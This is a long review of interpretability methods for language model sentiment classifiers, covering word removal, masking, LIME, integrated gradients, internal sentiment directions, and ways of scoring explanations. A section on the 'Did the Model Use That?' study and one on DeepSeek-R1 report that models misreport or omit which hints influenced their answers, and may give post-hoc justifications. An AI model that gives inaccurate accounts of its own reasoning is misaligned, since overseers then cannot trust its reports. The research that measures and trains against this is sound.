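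The position of a missing word seems to matter. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The researchers then deleted function words, such as "the" and "in", or masked them by blocking attention to and from them. Deletion generally hurt accuracy more than masking did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use the positions of function words, which deletion removes and masking preserves.

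This may overstate the problem for a leave-one-word-out test, which keeps all the other function words in place. The effects of masking also varied between training runs. "Masking" here doesn't mean inserting a mask symbol, which did more harm than deletion in one of Li's tests on memes.

### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing tokens. It removed 20%, 50% or 80% of them at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing tokens with mask symbols and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Replacing tokens with a language model's output was often more than 10 points worse than the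 best method, perhaps because filling in half a review adds much that wasn't in the original.

Their main argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but masking a word can produce one that mostly doesn't. They imagine training BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explaining its output by masking the word. This leaves only the mask symbol, which the model never saw in training, so the score depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose one training run gives the mask symbol a 0.50 probability of being negative and another gives it 0.90. If both models score "awful" at 0.95, masking it lowers the score by 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other, although they learned the same thing about "awful".

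Hase and colleagues' solution is to add a damaged copy of each text to the training set, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points, raised it on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points, and almost eliminated the differences between operators.

### LIME and fluent variants

LIME is more exposed to this problem than leave-one-word-out because it deletes many words at a time:

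1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Fit a linear equation that predicts the score from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Use each word's coefficient in the equation as its importance.

Deleting words might turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear equation but has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps with other words and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The model writes 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the classifier's label and half meant to push it toward another.

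Both methods were tested on BERT classifiers, with 50 texts for each of three tasks. The table gives each method's AUROC for ranking words that people had marked as important above unmarked words (0.5 is chance).

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

These scores measure plausibility, because they compare explanations with the words people marked, not the words BERT used. This standard also gives LIME-LLM an advantage. When it writes versions meant to change the label, it tends to replace words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words, which people also tend to mark.

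LIME's results are also strangely low. If broken text only added noise, the scores should fall toward 0.5, but LIME scores 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. Reversing its ranking for those sentences would give 0.745, which is better than LIME-LLM. The low score therefore has a systematic cause, which may not be the broken text.

LIME-LLM also measures something different. In the versions meant to change the label, its instructions forbid replacing important words with synonyms, so "terrible" might become "great" but not "poor". The importance of "terrible" then partly reflects its contrast with "great", which should be larger than its contrast with a neutral word or a gap. Fluent neutral substitutes would be easier to interpret in a lexicon test.

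### Must the model have seen masked text in training?

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit tests what a word contributed only if the model was trained on texts edited in the same way, a condition they call validity. Otherwise, they argue, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for masking. It learned language by predicting hidden tokens, with the hidden share varying at random from none to all, so the mask symbol came to mean "no information at this position". Most language models learn by predicting the next token and never see such a symbol. Basu and Chakraborty's results for GPT-2 show what can go wrong. They compared its explanations with random words, where chance would give a 50% win rate. The explanations won 59.8% of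 the time when the test deleted the remaining words, but only about 13% when it replaced them with padding or unknown-word symbols.

The rule is harder to apply to a classifier built on BERT, because exposure to masked text seems to be a matter of degree. BERT's general training included mask symbols, but its later training to classify reviews usually did not. Kim and colleagues refused to use the symbol for that reason, while Hase and colleagues found it to be one of the least harmful options.

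Even when a model is trained on masked text, masking a word can change what the sentence means. The model can handle "the soup was ___ good" sensibly, but the right label for that text may differ from the label for "the soup was not good". Training with mask symbols also doesn't make deletion valid, because a deleted word leaves no symbol behind.

### The case for testing the model as it is

The opposing view is that a model in use also receives broken text, so how it classifies such text is part of its real behaviour. Basu and Chakraborty make a related argument against F-Fidelity, which trains the model further on altered texts before testing it. They want to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model "as deployed", and further training produces a different model. For example, a restaurant chain would learn little about why its current classifier rejected a review by testing a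 retrained one.

Hase and colleagues concede that when a trained model's score falls after an edit, the edit caused the fall. They object to what people infer from the fall. If deleting "awful" lowers a model's score by 30 points, that effect is real however odd the remaining sentence is. But it does not show that the model treats "awful" as strong evidence of a bad review, because deleting a harmless word from the same place might have lowered the score nearly as much. The matched control words described earlier help rule out this possibility.

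The argument from deployment is also stronger for some edits than for others. Customers often leave words out, as in "food superb, service slow", so a review classifier will receive many texts with missing words. It will rarely receive "the service was and slow", and no customer types a mask symbol. A researcher can sample the edited reviews, mark the ones that could pass for real, and average each word's effect separately for the two groups. If "awful" has an effect of 0.28 in the natural-looking reviews and 0.30 in the others, the damage to the sentence hardly matters. If the effects are 0.10 and 0.40, the researcher should report 0.10 as the better estimate for ordinary reviews, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

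### Repeating the ranking with a second operator

Basu and Chakraborty recommend removing words in at least two ways and treating disagreement between the results as uncertainty. They tested explanations of seven language models on four tasks by keeping the 20% of tokens marked as most important and either deleting the rest or replacing them with words from other texts. In 5 of 28 cases, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether there was positive evidence for the explanation. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanation beat random words 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both figures were about 77%. Removing a single word should usually cause smaller disagreements than removing 80% of the text.

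For a lexicon test, deletion and a neutral substitute make a good pair, because a substitute of the same part of speech usually keeps the sentence grammatical. Two kinds of mask symbol would be a poor choice, since they could mislead in the same way. The researcher ranks the words by their average effect under each operator and compares the rankings. Here is an invented example:

| Word | Rank with deletion | Rank with neutral substitute | Difference |
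|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rude | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| bland | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| slow | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| dirty | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| cold | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the agreement, with d for the difference in ranks and n for the number of words:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 0.77

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings average 0. With only six words, unrelated rankings would agree this well about 5% of the time, so a real study needs more words. In a long list, many words have effects near zero, so their order is mostly noise. This noise lowers the correlation, so it helps to report how many of the top ten words the two rankings share, and how many words have effects in opposite directions.

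The researcher also needs a baseline for the correlation between operators. To get one, they can split the reviews into two random halves, rank the words in each half using deletion alone, and correlate the two rankings. If that correlation is only 0.80, a correlation of 0.77 between operators, measured on halves of the same size, is about as high as the data allow. If it is 0.98, the same 0.77 means the operators really do rank words differently, and the published table should give both effects for each word.

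## Do other methods explain decisions better than removing one word at a time?

Instead of removing words, researchers can calculate how sensitive the output is to each word, ask a language model which words it used, or change the model's internal numbers while it processes the text. Comparing these methods requires a way to score explanations, and the most common scores also work by removing words.

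### Three ways to score an explanation

Most scores start from the words that a method ranks highest. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls without them, so a high value is good:

comprehensiveness = score(full text) − score(text without the top words)

Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the top words remain, so a low value is good:

sufficiency = score(full text) − score(top words alone)

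Suppose a method picks "awful" and "slow" in the invented review of superb food and awful service. The probability of "negative" is 0.85 for the full review and 0.30 without these two words, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the classifier gives the text "awful slow" a probability of 0.97, sufficiency is −0.12, which is negative because the two words alone make the classifier more confident than the whole review does.

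The third score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, by comparing the method's words with words that people have marked. If people marked "awful and slow", the method found two of their three words and added no others, for an F1 of 0.80.

### Judging removal by removal

When an explanation consists of one word, its comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-word-out effect. A leave-one-word-out test picks the word with the largest effect, so no other method can score higher on this measure. That result follows from the definition of comprehensiveness and is not evidence that the test explains the model better.

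The result is less certain with longer lists of words. If "awful" and "terrible" are redundant, a leave-one-word-out ranking could put two trivial words above them and get a comprehensiveness near zero, while Shapley values would pick the right pair. Removing several words at once can expose this weakness, but it still favours methods that remove words in the same way as the score. A fairer comparison would use different methods for ranking and scoring, for example by deleting words to rank them and replacing them with neutral words to score the ranking.

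### Keeping the same amount of text

Another problem is that some explanations mark more words than others. Removing 20 words usually does more damage than removing eight, whichever method chose them. A 2024 method by Zhao and Shan tried to avoid cut-offs by using the attributions as probabilities. If a word has an attribution of 0.9, the test keeps it nine times out of ten and otherwise replaces its internal representation with zeros. The sufficiency score is the share of the damage that this avoids:

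soft sufficiency = (change with everything blanked − change with this text) / change with everything blanked

If blanking the whole text changes the model's output by 0.8 and blanking part of it changes the output by 0.6, the score is 0.25. Negative scores count as zero.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that a method can score higher on sufficiency by giving every word a high number. On film reviews, random attributions kept an average of 80 tokens and scored 0.132, while integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, kept 18 and scored 0.089. The random attributions outscored every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens.

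Huang and Chan's correction raises each attribution to a power, α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, with α = 0.5, attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 become 0.9 and 0.3, which raises their average from 0.45 to 0.6. The words' ranking by attribution stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve as the score.

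Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency for both models, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random attributions came second of nine methods for one model and first for the other on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept more than about half of the text. The researchers don't know whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

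The comparison did not include word deletion. The closest method was value zeroing, which blanks a token's representation inside the model. It had the best sufficiency on SST-2 for both models, but did worse than random attributions on comprehensiveness. A method's ranking can therefore depend on the score used, even when the amount of text is held constant.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so a computer can calculate the gradient for every word in one backward pass through the network. Like a leave-one-word-out test, a simple gradient can miss redundant words. For example, let a and t be the amounts of "awful" and "terrible" in a review, from 0 to 1, and suppose the score for "negative" is a + t − at. The gradient for "awful" is then 1 − t, which is zero in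 the full review because t is 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method starts from a baseline with no information, such as a row of padding symbols, and gradually changes it into the real text. The attribution of an input is:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path

In the example, t rises steadily from 0 to 1, so 1 − t averages 0.5. "Awful" and "terrible" each get 0.5, the same as their Shapley values, and the two attributions add up to the whole score.

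Huang and Chan used 16 steps along the path for integrated gradients. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of words, which makes the method attractive for long reviews, but it requires access to the model's weights. Most points on the path also don't correspond to real text, because a word can't be partly present in a review. In Huang and Chan's corrected comparison, integrated gradients scored better than random attributions on sufficiency in all ten combinations of dataset and model, but worse on comprehensiveness in five of them.

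### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement for a word by considering every possible one. Their attribution for a token is:

attribution = ln [P(response, given the prompt) / P(response, given the prompt with this token unknown)]

To get the denominator, the method puts each token in the vocabulary in that position, measures the probability of the same response, and averages the results, giving more weight to more likely tokens. The weights come from the language model itself, through Bayes' rule. If the response "negative" has a probability of 0.85 for the full review and an average probability of 0.81 with "awful" unknown, the attribution of "awful" is ln(0.85/0.81) ≈ 0.05.

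This is close to the BERT-based replacement method of Kim and colleagues, and it has the same weakness with words that are easy to guess. Shilpika and colleagues found that most tokens with attributions near zero had few likely alternatives.

One study compared its own method with occlusion, which removes or masks one token at a time, and with LIME, two gradient methods and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. The test covered six small models and seven prompts, including "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" The study reports that its method was usually better than the others or close to them on four measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it shows the results only in charts. Seven prompts are too few to show whether occlusion is worse in general, and none of them asked for a sentiment label.

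Unlike deletion, the method can list the words to which the model would have assigned a higher probability. In one prompt, a passage about a space probe began with the label "Passage", and Llama 3.2 1B gave a confused answer. The analysis showed that "Sentence" would have fitted that answer better. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model replied coherently that the answer was 1997.

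### LIME, gradients and the words people mark

In *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Wagner and Foster (2023) tested LIME and a simple gradient method on BERT classifiers that predict the opinion on a given topic in restaurant and laptop reviews. For "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired", the correct label is positive for location and negative for service. Annotators had already marked the words that expressed each opinion.

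To avoid confronting a classifier with unfamiliar masked text, Wagner and Foster trained new classifiers for each kind of masking. The table gives their accuracy when they could see only the chosen words, and when they could see everything else:

| Who or what chose the words | Only these words visible | These words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (a quarter of the words) | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Gradient (a quarter of the words) | 79.3% | 75.1% |
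| LIME (a quarter of the words) | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Annotators (the opinion on the topic) | 90.1% | 78.1% |

Classifiers that saw the whole sentence scored 84.6%, and those that saw only the topic and the sentence's length scored 69.3%. Hiding the quarter of the words that LIME picked therefore lowered the score as much as hiding all of them. LIME was better than the gradient method at finding informative words. Wagner and Foster also tried integrated gradients, which did no better than simple gradients.

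However, these results describe the retrained classifiers, and the original ones may have used other words. Wagner and Foster conclude from the 90.1% that the original classifiers don't make full use of the opinion words. Part of the gain may come from the annotators, who had already separated the opinion on service from the opinion on location. The annotators had also marked nothing in sentences without an opinion, so a completely masked sentence showed that the answer was neutral.

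Gradients and LIME agreed poorly with the annotators. Marking every word in a sentence gives an F1 of 60.6, and neither method beat that score by much or did so in every run. One reason is that the methods marked a fixed share of each sentence, while the annotators' phrases varied in length. When Wagner and Foster picked the best length for each sentence, F1 rose to 81.1 for gradients and 84.2 for LIME. Any ranking would gain somewhat from this change, because they used the annotators' answers to choose the lengths.

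The gradient method also often marked topic words like "food" and "service", which the annotators had left out. The classifier may need these words to find the right opinion, so marking them could count in the method's favour. A sentiment lexicon would also have left them out.

Wagner and Foster did not test leave-one-word-out, and earlier comparisons of LIME with gradients have given conflicting results about which is more faithful. A more decisive test would use a classifier with a known shortcut. For example, a researcher could add a nonsense word to every negative training review, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check which methods rank it first. Wagner and Foster cite a 2022 comparison by Bastings and colleagues that focused on finding such shortcuts.

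### Asking the model for its key words

The simplest alternative is to ask a language model which words led to its answer. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B for the most important words in 100 reviews from each of three collections. They also had the model first rewrite the review so that its label changed, then use both versions to name the key words in the original.

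To score the named words, they replaced them with mask symbols and asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the review's sentiment flipped. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label then changed:

| Reviews | Average length | Words named | GPT-4o, asked directly | GPT-4o, after rewriting | Llama 3, asked directly | Llama 3, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
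| Amazon | 11 words | 1 | 69% | 69% | 82% | 82% |
| SST-2 | 18 words | 1 | 62% | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| IMDB | 213 words | 3 | 44% | 46% | 65% | 70% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewriting can help, but the evidence is weak because the largest gain in the table is seven reviews out of 100 and most are smaller.

The bigger problem is that the score doesn't show whether the original words mattered. The model can fill each gap with a short phrase, and such a phrase can replace almost any word. In "The service was good", replacing "was" with "was anything but" flips the label, although "was" had little to do with the original decision. Tan and colleagues did not repeat the test with random words, which would have shown how often this happens. The results for long reviews are more impressive, because only three words in 213 are replaced and much of the remaining text can contradict the new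 phrases, but they also lack a comparison with random words.

Asking the model which words mattered takes one call, and the rewriting method takes four. Tan and colleagues reject LIME and SHAP because these methods need 100 to 1,000 calls per text. Removing each word of an 11-word Amazon review takes 12 calls if the model returns probabilities. A sensible compromise is to ask the model to name a few words and then remove them to test its answer. The prompt should allow words like "not". The rewriting method's instructions ruled out stop words, a category of common words that often includes "not" and "but".

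### Do a model's explanations mention predictive words?

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's written explanations with the words that drove a simpler logistic regression classifier. For each of 25,000 film reviews, Patil took up to five words that most supported the regression's prediction and up to five that most opposed it, then checked how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

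When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned 27.7% of the supporting words and 13.0% of the opposing ones. When it was wrong, they mentioned 21.2% and 19.8%. Patil found the same pattern in news articles and encyclopedia entries, and suggests that wrong predictions are associated with explanations that cite misleading words.

The pattern may have a simpler cause, and could arise even if every explanation were a justification made up after the prediction. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a review positive and the regression correctly labels it negative, the words that oppose the regression's prediction are the positive ones. DeepSeek-R1 would cite those same words to support its answer.

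Patil states that the comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, since the important words come from another model. A removal test on 7,458 news articles gives some evidence that DeepSeek-R1 uses those words too. Its accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words and 85.4% without random ones. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting words turned 276 correct answers into wrong ones and 230 wrong answers into correct ones. A sign test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence is borderline. Removing the opposing words had a much clearer effect, raising accuracy to 87.7%.

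A model's written explanation can include reasons that a list of single-word effects can't, such as that a review is sarcastic or that a hair in the soup is disgusting. But the explanation can't show whether those reasons influenced the label.

### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, published in October, tried to make such reports accurate by training. They gave models trivia questions along with a hint, such as a user's suggestion, and asked them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. A removal test determined the right report:

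1. Ask the question with the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it four times without the hint.
3. If the model gave the hinted answer in step 1, but at most once in step 2, the hint was influential.
4. If it didn't give the hinted answer in step 1, or gave it at least three times in step 2, the hint was not influential. Leave out the remaining cases.

Eleven leading models did badly at reporting which suggestions had influenced them. Nine disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71% of influential suggestions, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

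The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, corrects only the final line to match the removal test, and trains the model on the result. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and reached at least 0.85 for three other open models. Another method trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy then reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is what users see.

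The trained models still misreported some influences. Qwen3-8B hardly improved at reporting the influence of hints in the system prompt, which CREDIT's training had not covered. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on user suggestions alone, it got worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as search tools. In a broader test of the fully trained version, about one report in six was wrong.

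CREDIT covers whole pieces of information and has not been tried on single words. Adapting it would be difficult because removing one word seldom changes a label, so there would be few influential examples to learn from. Like word removal, it overlooks redundancy, since a hint that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential. However, the user gets the report along with the answer and doesn't have to run the model again.

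### Sentiment stored at a comma

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the steps between the input and the output. For each token, a language model holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The model can represent a property by how strongly a fixed pattern, called a direction, is present in that list.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found such a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families. One of their methods for finding it subtracts the average numbers for negative adjectives from those for positive ones. The direction also responds to context. In "You never fail", the numbers at "fail" look negative in the early layers and positive in later ones, after the model has incorporated "never".

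They then found that the models copy sentiment onto neutral tokens. In one test, Pythia read short stories and predicted how a character would feel. In one story, John hates parties, and the model had to predict whether he would feel excited or nervous about a gala. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those from a story in which John loves parties, keeping its attention pattern fixed so that it couldn't ignore the altered tokens. Replacing the numbers at "John hates parties" reduced the gap between the two answers' scores by 38%, and replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37%. When they added 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement about parties, the full stop after the statement mattered slightly more than the statement itself.

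The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues used reviews that contained commas and that Pythia had classified correctly. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Erasing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This is compatible with a leave-one-word-out test that gives a comma no effect. In "The service was awful, and we left", deleting "awful" removes the sentiment, but if the comma is deleted, the model can store that sentiment at another token. Removing words therefore shows where the information came from, while changing the model's internal numbers can show where it is stored. Storage at punctuation might also explain some of the surprisingly large effects that other researchers found when masking commas, though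 nobody has tested this.

### Two tests of emotion directions

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models use similar directions, derived from emotions, to classify sentiment. For the first, Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote about 50 short paragraphs for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. Radwan averaged the model's internal numbers for each category and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. To erase a direction v from the numbers h, the method subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

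h without v = h − (h · v)v

In August, Radwan reported that erasing this direction lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 percentage points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Erasing random directions lowered it by less than one point.

Radwan measured these drops in accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on each model's unaltered internal numbers, so they don't show that the language models would have given different answers. Erasing the direction disrupted the classifier, but the language models might still have reached the right answers from other information. Another of Radwan's experiments gives more reason for doubt, because adding the direction to the internal numbers made text from Llama and Mistral models more positive but had no clear effect on Qwen models, where erasing it had lowered accuracy the most.

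The random directions were also a weak control. They had the same length as the emotion direction, but models' internal numbers vary much more along some directions than others, so erasing a random direction may change very little.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, addressed both problems in November. They read the answer from the probabilities that two Qwen2.5 models gave to "positive" and "negative". They erased a set of directions for eight emotions at one layer and compared this with erasing random sets of directions, at first without matching the size of the change. On tweets, erasing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by more than nine points, while erasing random ones lowered it by less than one. But erasing the emotion directions also changed the models' internal numbers much more, by 4.7% compared with 0.8% for random directions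 in the smaller model, and by 8.1% compared with 0.35% in the larger one.

They therefore erased only part of the emotion directions in each text, so that both changes were the same size. The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points. The p-values include Holm's correction, a slightly less strict relative of Bonferroni's:

| Texts | Model size (parameters) | Loss from full removal | Extra loss over random, same size | Corrected p-value |
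|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5 billion | 9.3 | 2.4 | 0.002 |
| Tweets | 3 billion | 9.7 | 1.1 | 0.042 |
| SST-2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| SST-2 | 3 billion | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.11 |

The effects on tweets remained significant after the correction, but those on SST-2 did not. The models may still use emotion directions in film reviews. The extra loss of 0.7 points is only four sentences out of 600, and its uncorrected 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 1.5. Matching the size of the change also weakened the test. That size depends on the square of the fraction erased, so Khan and colleagues must have erased only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one.

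The results don't refute Radwan's either, because the models differ and Radwan erased one direction at every layer. But they suggest that a comparison with random directions can greatly exaggerate an effect when the changes differ in size. They also leave open whether emotion itself matters, because the emotion directions contained 41% to 67% of a direction for plain positive and negative sentiment, which could account for the effects.

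### Access and cost

The methods differ widely in the access they require and in what they cost. This table compares them for a 200-word review:

| Method | Access needed | Approximate cost | What it can show that removing single words can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-word-out | Output scores | 201 runs | |
| Integrated gradients | Model weights | 16 forward and backward passes | How redundant words share the credit |
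| LIME | Output scores | 100 to 10,000 runs | How much a word matters when other words are missing too |
| Averaging over the vocabulary | Token probabilities for any text | About 26 million runs with a 128,000-token vocabulary | Which words the model would have found more likely |
| Asking for key words | Text output | 1 to 4 calls | Which words the model gives as its reasons |
| Written explanation | Text output | 1 call | Reasons such as sarcasm that aren't single words |
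| CREDIT | Weights, for training | 1 call after training | Whether a hint mattered, without running the model again |
| Changing internal numbers | Model weights | 1 altered run, after a few hundred to find the direction | Where the model holds the sentiment |

Large studies can take much more computing time than these figures suggest. Wagner and Foster used 10,000 LIME samples per sentence and spent 93 days of GPU time running their classifiers for LIME, but less than nine days training them. Zhou and colleagues used about 650 hours of processor time. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most likely tokens in each position, which would greatly reduce the computation their method needs.

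A researcher with access to the model's weights can use integrated gradients to choose additional words to test that the lexicon misses. The method can rank all 200 words of a review in 16 steps, each of which takes perhaps three times as much computation as an ordinary run. If the researcher adds the ten highest-ranked unlisted words to the eight from the lexicon and removes each of the 18 in turn, the total computation is equivalent to about 67 ordinary runs, a third of what testing every word would take. Words like "spielberg" and "but" then have a chance of being tested, and the reported effects still come from running the model without each word.
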